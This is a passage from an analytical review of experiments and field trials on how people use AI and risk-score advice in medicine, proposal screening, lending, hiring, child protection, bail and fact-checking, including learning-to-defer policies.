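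Radiologists also followed wrong advice about as often when the AI gave step-by-step reasoning as when it gave the short answer. When the AI's diagnosis was right, they agreed with it 91% of the time if the reasoning was sound and 94% if it contained errors. Radiologists who judged the diagnosis by its reasoning should have agreed less often when the reasoning was faulty, although some no doubt already knew the answer and ignored the reasoning.

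The two studies therefore disagree less than they appear to. Xu and colleagues kept the predictions the same and changed only the explanation, which did not help their doctors. Spitzer and colleagues changed both, and the gain they found is uncertain once the quality of the advice is held equal. Some real difference may remain, since the radiologists could compare the AI's argument with a written description of the patient, whereas the doctors diagnosing skin conditions had only a photograph. Written arguments also helped with the law-school logic questions, where readers could check each step against the text.

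The list of five diagnoses had the clearest effect. Radiologists who saw it mostly accepted the AI's first diagnosis even when it was wrong, although doctors learn to list alternatives so that they don't settle on one too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a long list looks complete, which discourages people from thinking of other diagnoses. However, the AI was wrong about different cases in each format, so some of the difference may come from how plausible each error looked.

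Radiologists were more accurate with GPT-4's help than without it (augmentation), but GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists, so there was no synergy. The researchers used a version from early 2024, which was already old when the radiologists took part in late 2025.

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 180 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The history improved their diagnoses, but on average the AI's predictions did not, even though the AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight relative to their own evidence. They also treated the two as independent, an error that Amin and colleagues later called correlation neglect.

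### Screening proposals at MIT Solve

Explanations may matter more when nobody can look up the right answer. MIT Solve, a programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that funds social ventures, receives more than 2,000 applications a year, and its staff reject about half of them at a first screening. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues ran an experiment on this step in 2024, described in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*. The 228 evaluators each screened some of 48 real health proposals and made 3,002 decisions in total to pass or reject them. Seventy-two of the evaluators were staff, judges or others connected with MIT Solve, and most of the rest were students.

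GPT-4 judged each proposal on five criteria. Each evaluator worked under two of three conditions: no AI, a recommendation alone, or a recommendation with a written rationale. An on-screen timer counted down from two and a half minutes for each proposal. The table shows how often the evaluators' decisions matched the AI's.

| | No AI | Recommendation only | Recommendation with rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
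| All proposals | 54% | 73% | 75% |
| AI would pass the proposal | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| AI would reject the proposal | 38% | about 60% | 65% |

The recommendation itself produced most of the change. Adding a rationale affected only rejections, mainly those based on matters of opinion, such as whether a proposal was good enough to deserve an outside reviewer's time. On these, evaluators followed the AI 12 points more often when they saw a rationale. The rationale made no significant difference on factual criteria, such as whether a prototype existed. An evaluator can look for a prototype in the application, but has no similar way to check whether a proposal is "good enough".

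Following the AI more often would improve decisions if its rejections were right, so the researchers had experts rate the proposals to check. In ESSEC Knowledge's podcast interview *The Human-AI Oversight Paradox*, co-author Charles Ayoubi said that when the AI wrongly recommended rejecting a good proposal, evaluators overrode it 80% of the time if they saw only its recommendation, and 40% of the time if they also saw its rationale.

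Across all the AI's rejections, right and wrong, overrides fell only from about 40% to 35%. Evaluators were therefore about twice as likely to override a wrong rejection as a rejection in general when they saw only the recommendation, but only slightly more likely when they also saw the rationale. Ayoubi did not say how many proposals the AI had wrongly rejected. The AI recommended rejecting only 28 in total, so the drop from 80% to 40% in overrides of wrong rejections could depend on a handful of proposals.

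The study's findings on overall decision quality changed between versions. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, report that evaluators chose better with AI advice than without it, whether or not the advice included a rationale. A later version, quoted by Wright (2026) in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reports better decisions only when the advice had no rationale. In both versions, adding a rationale made evaluators more likely to follow the advice but did not improve their decisions.

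"Better" here means closer to the ratings of an expert panel, and nobody yet knows which ventures will succeed. The countdown may also have encouraged evaluators to rely on the rationale instead of reading the application. Evaluators who clicked around the screen more overrode the AI's factual rejections more often, especially when they saw a rationale. But people who already doubt a recommendation probably click more, so this does not show that closer reading leads to more overrides.

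### Discriminatory advice

Employers and banks often keep a person in the process partly to stop an algorithm from treating some groups unfairly. That person has to notice a bias that may be hard to see in any single case.

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested whether explaining an AI model's advice helps clinicians make diagnoses. They gave 457 hospital clinicians short descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute breathing failure. The clinicians' diagnoses were 73% accurate without AI. Advice from an ordinary model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and by 4.4 points with heatmaps as explanations.

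The researchers also built models with crude biases, one of which diagnosed pneumonia in patients simply because they were 80 or older. Advice from the biased models lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without heatmaps and 9.1 points with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The heatmaps showed these models responding to irrelevant parts of the X-ray, but few clinicians seem to have used this information. Nobody would choose those models today, but the study is still a useful test of whether clinicians can recognize a warning in a heatmap.

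For *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), the European Commission's Joint Research Centre recruited about 1,400 HR and banking professionals in Germany and Italy to choose between applicants for a job or a loan. They received advice either from an AI that discriminated by gender or from one programmed to be fair. They followed the discriminatory AI as often as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. Decisions made with the fair AI were less biased, although participants' own prejudices still affected their choices. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests before fairness. The researchers concluded that overseers need guidance on when to override the AI.

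The professionals may have failed partly because discrimination is a pattern across cases. If an AI prefers a man to a similarly qualified woman once, there may be a legitimate reason. An overseer would need to see that it prefers the man in, say, 70 of 100 such pairs. An auditor with all 100 recommendations could find that pattern in minutes, but someone deciding one application at a time never sees it.

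An explanation can reveal bias in a single case by showing that the model subtracted points for gender. Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, tested this with participants who acted as lenders and saw an AI's predictions of who would default. When explanations revealed that the AI penalised women or borrowers who were not white, participants overrode its recommendations more often. The recommendations maximised profit, so a count of right and wrong overrides would have scored some of these as mistakes. Participants were putting fairness ahead of repayment, and accuracy does not measure whether they were right to do so.

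Chan also found that when participants' bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the AI's predictions but avoided its explanations. They avoided the explanations less when these were purely financial or when the borrowers' demographics were hidden, which suggests that they were avoiding evidence of discrimination in particular. Staff who have a financial reason to ignore an explanation may therefore not read it if it is optional.

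It may be more reliable to correct the model before anyone sees its advice. Xu and colleagues trained their classifiers to be about equally accurate on light and dark skin. Lay people's accuracy on the two differed by 3.2 points without the classifiers' advice and by 1.7 points with it. The doctors' gap also shrank, from 4.6 points to 2.9, though with much more uncertainty. Xu and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Groh and colleagues in which an AI that was right only 47% of the time widened the gap for doctors.

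### Judging before or after seeing the advice

Zewe reports that the researchers suggest users form their own diagnosis first and the AI then point out other diagnoses to consider. In both skin experiments, Xu and colleagues randomly assigned half of the experimental conditions to be human-first and half to be AI-first. People in the human-first groups made a diagnosis, saw the AI's output and diagnosed again. People in the AI-first groups saw the output from the start and then reconsidered with it hidden, so that everyone made two decisions and had the same information by the end.

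The order made no detectable difference to final accuracy. The gap was half a point for lay people and two points for doctors, with an interval for doctors of about -9 to +5 points. The AI-first order did seem to make people more deferential. Xu and colleagues call participants deferential if they were right only on cases that the AI also got right. Among lay people, the deferential share was on average 8.4 points higher in the AI-first groups, but this was no longer significant after adjustment for other differences between participants. Among doctors, the largest increase was 19 points, for those who saw written explanations.

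Xu and colleagues call this clear evidence for a human-first workflow, which is too strong. If AI-first advice makes people follow more wrong answers but final accuracy stays the same, either the advice also helps them get other cases right or its effect on wrong answers is too small to matter. Forced thinking in the food experiment by Buçinca and colleagues also had both benefits and drawbacks. Spitzer and colleagues cite evidence for the opposite order. Research on older diagnostic software found that suggestions improved accuracy if doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis, but helped little afterwards. An early suggestion may remind a doctor of a rare disease they had not yet considered.

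A human-first order, in which staff judge each case before seeing the AI's advice, has better justifications than accuracy. It gives an agency the record of unaided judgements it needs to evaluate its staff's overrides and switches. It also keeps the person's opinion independent, which matters if the agency wants to treat it as a second opinion. However, staff must make a full unaided judgement on every case, including the many that the AI would have got right immediately.

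### Whether expertise protects

Xu and colleagues also gave the doctors' task to 320 medical students. This is a fairer test of expertise than comparing doctors with lay people on a different task. The share of deferential participants was about seven percentage points higher among the students than among the doctors, and it was lower among participants who knew more about skin disease. Columbia DBMI describes clinical experience as protection against the AI's mistakes.

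But people can be counted as deferential without deferring. The AI was wrong on only two or three of each participant's 12 cases. Someone who is right 11.5% of the time and ignores the AI would get all of those cases wrong about three times out of four, and would then be classed as deferential. The measure therefore doesn't distinguish following bad advice from being unable to diagnose the case. This also affects the study's finding that the people who deferred most were the least accurate to begin with. Among lay people, the deferential group had been right 65.8% of the time unaided and the rest 72.5%, but some of that gap results from how the study defined deference.

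In other experiments, expertise seemed to make less difference. At MIT Solve, rationales influenced staff and judges about as much as they influenced students. However, the study counted anyone affiliated with the programme as an expert, and familiarity with a competition may not make someone good at spotting promising ventures. The clinicians in the study by Jabbour and colleagues treated such patients as part of their job and still followed models with absurd biases. In the radiology experiment, step-by-step reasoning seemed to help radiologists with more than 12 years' experience about as much as those with less.

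Being a professional therefore seems to offer little protection against bad advice. It probably matters more whether the person could have solved the case without help, as the endoscopists mostly could when they rejected bad advice about colorectal lesions. Family doctors, for example, are professionals but have little expertise in diagnosing a rare skin lymphoma, according to the figures from Xu and colleagues.

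Skin specialists might therefore gain more from explanations than family doctors do. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* found that dermatologists were more confident in their diagnoses and trusted the system more when it explained its answers. Greater confidence and trust are not improvements in themselves. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025) tracked dermatologists' eye movements and reported that their accuracy also improved with explanations.

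### Missing patients and rare errors

Most of these professionals judged vignettes, which are short written or pictured cases with no real person waiting for the decision. Vignettes let researchers give everyone the same case with a known answer, but they leave out much of the information a professional would normally use. The doctors diagnosing skin conditions did not know the patient's age or history and could not touch the rash or ask how long it had been there. This probably makes the AI look better relative to the doctors than it would in a clinic. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists made better diagnoses when they saw the patient's history.

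Vignettes also remove the consequences of a wrong decision. Spitzer and colleagues paid no bonus for correct diagnoses, reasoning that doctors do not normally receive one, but doctors do normally have a patient who may come to harm and a reputation to lose. Real stakes may not make people check the AI more carefully, since a financial stake made Chan's lenders avoid explanations. In Chan's secondary experiment, people also undervalued explanations that would have complemented their private information and improved their decisions.

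As in the laboratory studies, the AI was wrong far more often than a good working system would be, in between a sixth and a third of the skin and radiology cases. The model by Vasconcelos and colleagues implies that checking becomes less worthwhile as errors become rarer. According to research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, described in Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, organisations may then find it harder and more expensive to motivate people to check. Suppose checking a case takes effort worth $1 to an employee, who earns a bonus only for catching an error. A $5 bonus makes checking worthwhile if one case in five is wrong, but the bonus would have to be $1,000 if only one in 1,000 is wrong.

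*Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, found signs of this problem among professional recruiters. Dell'Acqua hired 181 recruiters to assess 44 CVs and varied the quality of the AI that advised them. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on the CVs and assessed them less accurately than those with the worse AI. A hospital or bank that improves its algorithm could therefore lose some of the benefit if its staff become less careful.

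Accuracy on vignettes also counts all mistakes equally. Spitzer and colleagues did not assess the harm that wrong diagnoses could cause, and few other researchers have done so. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* found only six studies that examined whether explanations affected safety. Two reported a benefit, two harm, one had mixed results and one found no effect.

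## Randomised trials in child protection and the courts

A field trial can measure how an algorithm's advice affects people, which a vignette study cannot, because no real patient is treated according to a doctor's answers. Researchers randomly choose which real cases come with the advice, let staff decide as usual, and compare what then happens to the people involved. Such trials are rare in public services. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2026) report one from a child-protection agency in Colorado, where they used hospital records to see whether children came to less harm.

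### A score at the morning meeting

The county, one of Colorado's largest, sends most hotline reports to a team that meets the next weekday morning. About five social workers, including at least one supervisor, hear the caller's account, look up the family's history and type notes into a shared document. They must all agree on whether to send an investigator, and they send one in about 30% of cases. The county offers voluntary help to some of the other families, and the rest often never learn that anyone reported them.

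During the trial, teams could also look up a score from 1 to 20 for each child. Like Allegheny County's score, it reflects the estimated chance that the agency will remove the child from home within two years. That chance is below 0.5% at a score of 1, 14% at 15 and 48% at 20. According to the trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists record their plans in advance, the 5% at highest risk score 20. The developers fitted the model to about 500,000 records of reported children. If one child was later removed and another was not, the model ranks the removed child higher about 76% of the time.

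The score drew mainly on the family's past contact with the agency and did not include the new allegation, which the team had just heard. Workers could already look up nearly everything that went into the score, so it mainly saved them effort. It came with no explanation of why it was high or low.

Managers encouraged teams to consult the score but did not require them to, and the teams kept full control of the decision. Their training used examples in which the score should not determine the decision. For example, state law requires an investigation of a clear allegation of sexual abuse, even if the family has no history with the agency. A child with a long history may score high, but the agency should not investigate if the new allegation does not meet the legal definition of abuse or neglect.

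From November 2020 to March 2022, the trial randomly assigned each household to a group in which the team could see its scores or one in which it could not. Children who were reported again stayed in the same group. The analysis covers 4,681 children, and the teams' notes record a score for at least 73% of the children who had one available.

### Less harm from the same number of investigations

Grimon and Mills combined six kinds of hospital visit into a "harm index", counting visits starting 30 days after the report. The p-value in the table is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the score had no effect.

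| Outcome per child | Without score | Change with score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm index (standard deviations) | 0 | -0.05 | 0.046 |
| High-priority admissions | 0.543 | -13% | 0.11 |
| Injury admissions | 0.166 | -21% | 0.07 |
| Avoidable emergency visits | 0.137 | -12% | 0.34 |
| Visits related to drugs or alcohol | 0.079 | -44% | 0.06 |
| Assault or self-harm | 0.015 | -34% | 0.14 |
| Diagnosed maltreatment | 0.012 | -16% | 0.59 |

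Injury admissions fell by about 3.4 per 100 children. The share of children with extremely high harm, the worst 1% of the whole sample, fell from 1.5% to about 0.6%, although the researchers had not planned that comparison.

All six kinds of visit became less common, but none of the changes is statistically significant by itself at the usual 5% level. The 90% interval for the fall in injuries is about 2% to 39%. The fall in the harm index is only just significant, and the researchers had registered the index's six components but not how they would combine them. Most other ways of combining them give similar results. The weakest result comes from a simple count of distinct visits, which fell by 13% (p = 0.10).

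Software errors also disturbed the random assignment. Grimon and Mills excluded 238 children whose original group they could no longer determine, and another 80 moved from the group without scores to the group with them. If we assume that none of those 80 had harmful visits, the p-value for the harm index rises to 0.10. The trial is therefore reasonable evidence that the score protected children, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

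### How the teams' choices changed

The teams investigated about the same share of children whether or not they could see the score. This was true at every score level, including high scores. An agency that tracked only how often staff agreed with the score would have concluded that they ignored it.

With the score, the teams chose different children to investigate. Among children the teams decided not to investigate, the harm index was 0.06 standard deviations lower when the teams had the score. The initial decision sent no investigator to any of these children, so teams with the score were probably better at recognising who was safe. When the teams had the score, investigators, who did not normally see it, also found injuries on 11% of the children they visited, up from 6% without it.

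These estimates imply that the redirected investigations did a lot of good. About 70% of children were not investigated. If they were 0.06 standard deviations safer than the uninvestigated children were without the score, the 30% who were investigated must have started out at greater risk, by 0.06 × 0.7/0.3, or 0.14. Yet for the overall index to fall by 0.05, the investigated children must have ended up about 0.03 better off than those investigated without the score. The investigations would then have prevented about 0.17 standard deviations more harm per investigated child.

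That is a large effect, given that only about 3% of investigated children enter foster care within 90 days. It could come from a few very serious cases, because the 1% of children with the worst scores were between 2.6 and 29 standard deviations above average. Alternatively, the trial may overestimate the benefit.

### Attention to what the score leaves out

Grimon and Mills suggest that the score spared workers from having to piece together a family's history, so they could think about how that history bore on the new allegation. With the score, the share of discussion notes that mentioned siblings or custody rose from 59% to 63%, and the share containing words about time or urgency, such as "new", "prior" or "immediate", rose from 65% to 69%.

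The benefit was also concentrated in the harder cases. The score reduced the harm index by about 0.10 in the half of cases where the notes contained a sign of uncertainty, such as "unclear" or a question mark, and made no difference in the other half. Similarly, it reduced harm in cases with long discussions but not in those with short ones.

Word counts are a crude measure of what people think about. Teams may have mentioned siblings more often because the screen listed a score for each child. The word "prior" may refer to the history that the score summarises. When the researchers used the topics of the notes to predict which teams had seen a score, the prediction was only slightly better than chance. They also can't rule out that any number on the screen, high or low, would have reminded workers to consider the family's history. A third group that saw a reminder or a short summary of that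 history could have tested this.

If the proposed mechanism is right, a tool can help in ways that the usual distinction between following and rejecting advice does not capture. The Colorado score made no recommendation, and workers benefited without moving their decisions towards it. Wildeman similarly found that caseworkers were unlikely to change a decision to match a score. The Colorado workers knew what their score contained and what it lacked, and they had the missing information in front of them.

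### Predicted risk and the benefit of intervening

Teams made better choices without investigating high-scoring children more often, even though those children came to more harm. This is possible because the child at highest risk is not always the one whom an investigation would help most. Let Y₀ be the harm a child would suffer without an investigation and Y₁ the harm with one. Risk is the expected value of Y₀, while the benefit of investigating is the expected value of Y₀ − Y₁.

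Suppose one family has a high risk score and a caseworker who already visits every week. Another investigation might lower the chance of a serious injury from 20% to 19%. A second family has a low score, but a violent new partner has just moved in, and an investigation would lower the chance from 8% to 3%. Ranking families by risk puts the first one ahead, although investigating families like the second would prevent five times as many injuries.

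Something like this may have happened in Colorado, where the agency had investigated 30% of the highest-scoring children within the previous year. Grimon and Mills suggest that workers judged how much a new investigation would add. But the trial could not measure the benefit for each child, so this is an inference from the flat investigation rates and the better outcomes.

The score does not measure Y₀ directly either, since it predicts removal rather than harm.

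### Estimating what the algorithm would have done alone

The trial had no group in which the score alone decided whom to investigate. State law requires the agency to investigate some low-scoring children and forbids it to investigate some high-scoring ones, so the trial could not have included such a group. Grimon and Mills therefore used the group without scores to estimate the result of deciding by score alone. They compared the teams' choices with those of a hypothetical algorithm that investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores.

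| | Algorithm would investigate | Algorithm would not investigate |
|---|---|---|
| Team investigated | Harm is known | Assume harm would have been no worse |
| Team did not investigate | Subtract an assumed benefit, R | Harm is known |

The difficulty arises when the team and the algorithm disagree. For a child whom only the team investigated, nobody knows what would have happened without the investigation. The researchers assumed that it had achieved nothing, which favours the algorithm. For a child whom only the algorithm would have selected for investigation, they subtracted R from the child's actual harm and tried a range of values for R. Harm could not fall below the level of a child with no relevant hospital visits. After the report, 57% of the children had no hospital visit of any kind, so an investigation could not have improved their measured outcome, however large R was.

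Teams with the score did better than this best case for the algorithm when R was below one standard deviation, but the difference could be due to chance. For larger values of R, the two did about equally well. Grimon and Mills conclude that people with the algorithm outperformed either alone. The comparison with unaided teams comes from random assignment, so the trial supports augmentation. Their case for synergy is weaker. Clearly beating the algorithm's best case would have been strong evidence, but the two were statistically indistinguishable, so the algorithm alone could have been much worse than the teams or nearly as good.

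The estimate also covers only one way to automate the decision. It gives every child the same R and ranks children by the predicted chance of removal. An algorithm might do better if it predicted hospital visits or the benefit of an investigation, or if it could read the allegation. The trial cannot show that people with a score would outperform those systems.

A second analysis examines whether the agency should require investigations at the top of the scale, much as Allegheny's default encourages them. Among children who scored 20 but were not investigated, harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when teams could not see the score and 0.1 above when they could. Teams that could see the score had apparently already found many of the endangered children whom a mandatory rule would have caught, although the improvement has a p-value of 0.07.

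The algorithm alone would also have investigated more Hispanic and low-income children than the unaided teams did. This estimate is more reliable because it uses only the scores and doesn't require guessing what an investigation achieves.

The results for Black children are much less certain. In the main analysis, teams without scores investigated low-scoring Black children more often than other low-scoring children, by 43 percentage points. With scores, that gap almost disappeared. But the trial included only 170 Black children, and some of the groups in this comparison may have had as few as 23. The preregistered version of the analysis showed no significant change. Gaps in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income also appeared to shrink by more than half, but none of these changes was statistically significant. An earlier draft reported a highly significant result for the four gaps together,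 but Grimon and Mills have since traced that result to a software error.

### More services and placements in Northampton County

A second trial also found a benefit, but through a different mechanism. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) studied 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, Pennsylvania. Whether supervisors saw a risk score alongside the usual case records was random. When supervisors saw the score, the county placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and gave them more services, while little changed for lower-risk children. Later reports of maltreatment fell. The researchers found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities.

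The tools probably do not explain the difference, since the centre that built Colorado's tool also won the contract for Northampton's (CSDA, 2021). The decisions differed more. Colorado's teams chose which families to visit, with limited staff and strict legal criteria. The total number of visits did not rise, so they could improve mainly by choosing different families. Northampton's supervisors decided which cases needed closer scrutiny, and the county could respond with extra services or a placement.

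The score was also more relevant to the decision in Northampton, because a predicted chance of removal bears directly on whether a child may need foster care but only indirectly on whether a new allegation deserves a visit. A warning may also have helped supervisors more than it helped a team that had just discussed the family. In StateScoop's *Why don’t more child welfare agencies use predictive risk models?*, Baron describes the score as a nudge to supervisors and workers "to pay particular attention to that family", without prescribing what they should do. These explanations are plausible, but neither trial tested them, and the counties differ in many other ways.

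Baron reads the fall in repeat reports as a sign that children were safer, but fewer injuries would be stronger evidence. A child in foster care no longer lives with the parents whom a teacher or neighbour might report, so more placements could reduce reports even if the children were no better off. In Colorado, hospital visits for harm fell without a detectable change in the number of repeat reports, which Grimon and Mills call an imperfect and noisy measure.

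People also disagree about whether more placements are a benefit. StateScoop cites a United Nations report that criticises American agencies for removing children for "neglect" that often stems from poverty. When a high score leads to more removals, it helps cause the outcome it predicts. The model will then look more accurate than it is, and if the county later refits it to these cases, the new version will partly reflect the effect of the old scores on removals.

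Northampton's hotline has also used the score in a way that leaves less room for judgement. According to a local news report, *New AI tool helps Northampton Co. determine which child abuse reports*, supervisors ran the tool on reports that a screener had decided to close. If the score was between 1 and 8, they did not have to read the file. The Colorado teams seem to have been good at noticing alarming facts that the score left out, but a supervisor who doesn't read the file can't do this.

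Grimon and Mills also describe a third trial, by Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman, of a similar tool at another agency. Discussions became slightly shorter and investigation rates changed somewhat. But families got a new random assignment each time someone reported them, so many ended up in both groups, and the pandemic disrupted the work. The trial was too weak to detect effects on children.

*Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools* (2026), a brief from the US Administration for Children and Families (ACF), cites randomised trials among its reasons for promoting risk models. ACF has also awarded $6 million to 10 jurisdictions to try the models. Those agencies may not get the same results if their staff decide alone, have less information about the new allegation, or treat the score as an instruction.

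### A risk score for bail decisions

Results from the courts are less encouraging. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner, Huang, Imai and others, 2024) describes a trial of a pretrial risk score, which helps a judge decide whether to require cash bail, the money an accused person must put up to go free before trial. The judge received the score in randomly chosen cases and always made the final decision.

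The researchers count requiring cash bail as correct if the accused would have broken the rules without it, for instance by missing a court date, and as a mistake if not. But once a judge has required bail, nobody can observe what the accused would have done without it.

Random assignment gets round this problem when comparing the judge with and without the score. Take two groups of 1,000 cases. Let N be the unknown number in each group who would break the rules without cash bail, which should be about the same in both because chance formed the groups. Let b be the number required to post bail, and m the number released without it who then break the rules. Of those required to post bail, N − m would have broken the rules, so the other b − (N − m) are errors. Adding the m mistaken releases gives

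errors = 2m + b − N.

N, the number of people who would break the rules if released, cancels when one group's errors are subtracted from the other's. Suppose that without the score, the judge requires bail in 300 cases and 140 of the people released break the rules. With the score, the figures are 320 and 130. The judge makes 580 − N errors in both groups. The score prevents 10 mistaken releases but causes 10 more unnecessary bail decisions, so accuracy does not improve.

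This method also assumes that the score affects the accused only through the judge's decision. The researchers call the trial "single-blinded" because people who don't know whether the judge saw a score can't react to it.

Estimating how accurate decisions based on the score alone would have been is harder, for much the same reason as in Colorado. If the judge releases someone for whom the score would have required bail, the outcome shows which decision was right. But if the judge requires bail and the score would not have, no one can observe what would have happened without bail, so the data can only set upper and lower limits on the score's errors.

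Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the score did not make the judge's decisions about cash bail more accurate. Replacing the judge with the score or a large language model made the decisions less accurate. The study first appeared in 2024 and language models have improved greatly since, so the finding about language models may not hold for current ones.

In the pooled laboratory experiments, people who outperformed the AI usually gained from its advice. But the judge here, who apparently also outperformed the AI, had no measurable gain. Perhaps the score mostly repeated what the judge could already see in the file. The result may also reflect one person's habits, since Grimon and Mills note that an earlier evaluation by Imai and colleagues covered only one judge.

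Counting errors in this way requires no assumption about how well bail works, whereas the Colorado estimate had to assume a benefit from each investigation. But it counts bail as correct for anyone who would have broken the rules without it, even if bail would not have stopped them. The measure therefore shows how well judges recognise risk, and a score could improve accuracy on it without making the public any safer.

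In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre (2026) reviewed the evidence on AI in judicial decisions and concluded that these tools have so far changed judges' pretrial and sentencing decisions only slightly, if at all.

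## Trials of dividing cases between machine and person

In the trials in child protection and the courts, a person decided every case. An agency can instead let the machine decide some cases by itself and pass the rest to a person, which researchers call deferral. This stops people from lowering accuracy by overriding the machine where it is usually right, but they still decide the cases where it is more likely to be wrong.

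### The rule in ten cases

For each case x, let m(x) be the machine's chance of error and p(x) the person's. The machine decides the case if

m(x) < p(x)

and otherwise passes it on. Nobody knows these chances exactly. In practice, an agency estimates m from the machine's confidence score and p from people's past decisions on similar cases.

The table gives an invented example. The last column adds up the chances of error to give the average number of errors in the ten cases.

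| Case | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine's chance of error | 1% | 2% | 3% | 5% | 8% | 12% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 45% | 1.66 |
| Person's chance of error | 10% | 10% | 15% | 15% | 20% | 20% | 15% | 20% | 25% | 30% | 1.80 |
| Lower of the two | 1% | 2% | 3% | 5% | 8% | 12% | 15% | 20% | 25% | 30% | 1.21 |

The machine decides cases 1 to 6 and the person decides cases 7 to 10. Together they make 1.21 errors on average, fewer than either would make alone. If staff time is scarce, the agency can add a margin c to p(x), so that the machine decides when m(x) < p(x) + c. With a margin of six percentage points, the machine would also decide case 7, and the average would rise to 1.26 errors.

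Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018) introduced this approach as "learning to defer" in *Predict Responsibly*. Earlier systems passed cases to a person whenever the machine's confidence was low, without considering whether the person would do any better. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed how to train the machine's predictions and its deferral rule together, using examples of the expert's decisions. Training can then focus on the cases the expert finds difficult.

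The rule can fail if either estimate is wrong. Suppose the machine is overconfident about cases 5 and 6, where its real chances of error are 45% and 50%. It still keeps both cases, and the average rises to 1.96 errors, more than the person would make alone. Staff never see those two cases, so they can't notice or correct the errors. If a machine's scores are consistently too high, the agency can correct them by comparing past scores with outcomes. But no correction will help if the machine is equally confident when right and wrong.

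An agency may also overestimate how well its staff handle hard cases, especially if it has measured their accuracy only on an ordinary mix of cases. Suppose their real chances of error on cases 7 to 10 are 35%, 40%, 45% and 50%. Deferral would then lead to 2.01 errors, compared with 1.66 for the machine alone. Staff may also get worse under deferral because they no longer practise on easy cases. Bainbridge's plant operators lost their skills through the same lack of practice.

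### Fact-checkers and confident predictions

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025; updated January 2026) tested deferral in an online fact-checking experiment. To find out which cases to automate, the researchers first measured how accurate people were at each level of AI confidence. They asked 1,501 American adults to judge 30 statements each from a Wikipedia-based database. Participants could search the web and earned 35 cents for each correct answer. They also saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each statement was true. GPT-4o had no web access, and the researchers had calibrated its estimates against the known answers.

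Let x be the AI's probability that a statement is true, and V(x) the share of such statements that people judge correctly after seeing x. Without a person, the AI would answer "true" if x is above one half and "false" if it is below, and would be right with probability x or 1 − x. Automating the decision is therefore better when

max(x, 1 − x) > V(x).

This is the deferral rule again, written in terms of accuracy instead of error.

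People who saw the AI's probabilities were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the AI alone (73.3%), but people and the AI did well on different statements. When the AI's probability was 50%, so the AI could only guess, people were right 62% of the time. When the probability was below 33% or above 69%, people would have done better to follow the AI.

Participants noticed when the AI was confident, spending about 40% less time on a statement when the AI gave a probability of 100% rather than 50%. They still overrode it too often, mainly because they trusted their own judgement too much. Of the statements they marked as definitely false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, compared with only 0.1 for correcting people's distrust of the AI. The radiologists in Agarwal's 2023 experiment, by contrast, distrusted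 the AI but were not overconfident.

According to these results, the best policy was to automate every statement with a probability below 33% or above 69% and pass the rest to people along with the AI's probability. The researchers tested this and four other policies on 2,000 new participants. The times in the table are averages over all statements, including those nobody had to read.

| Policy | Accuracy | Time per statement |
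|---|---|---|
| People decide everything, no AI | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People decide everything, with the AI's probability | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| People decide everything, with one of three AI ratings | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest unaided | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest with its probability | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

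The best policy was 2.6 points more accurate than giving people advice on every statement, and it took less than half as much of their time. It also beat the AI alone by 1.6 points, so the people contributed something. But a probability near 50% doesn't help a person much, and showing people the AI's probability on the remaining statements added only 0.2 points, which could easily be due to chance.

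A more elaborate way of combining the two would also have helped little. The researchers estimate that a statistical rule using both the AI's and the person's probabilities would have reached 75.3%.

These results come from lay people judging politically neutral statements with an AI that is now old. A current model that can search the web would probably be confident about far more of the statements, leaving fewer for people. Researchers would then have to work out the best thresholds again.

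### Evidence or explanation on the hard cases

The advice in that experiment was only a number, but Jain and colleagues tested other kinds of help on a similar task, in which online raters checked the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. An AI fact-checker searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times. Its confidence was the share of its valid answers that matched the most common one.

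The automated fact-checker judged 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences correctly, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of several raters. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the raters were right 71.3% of the time and the fact-checker 60.5%. Giving those sentences to the raters produced about 30 more correct judgments and raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences, so the gain on new ones might be a little smaller.

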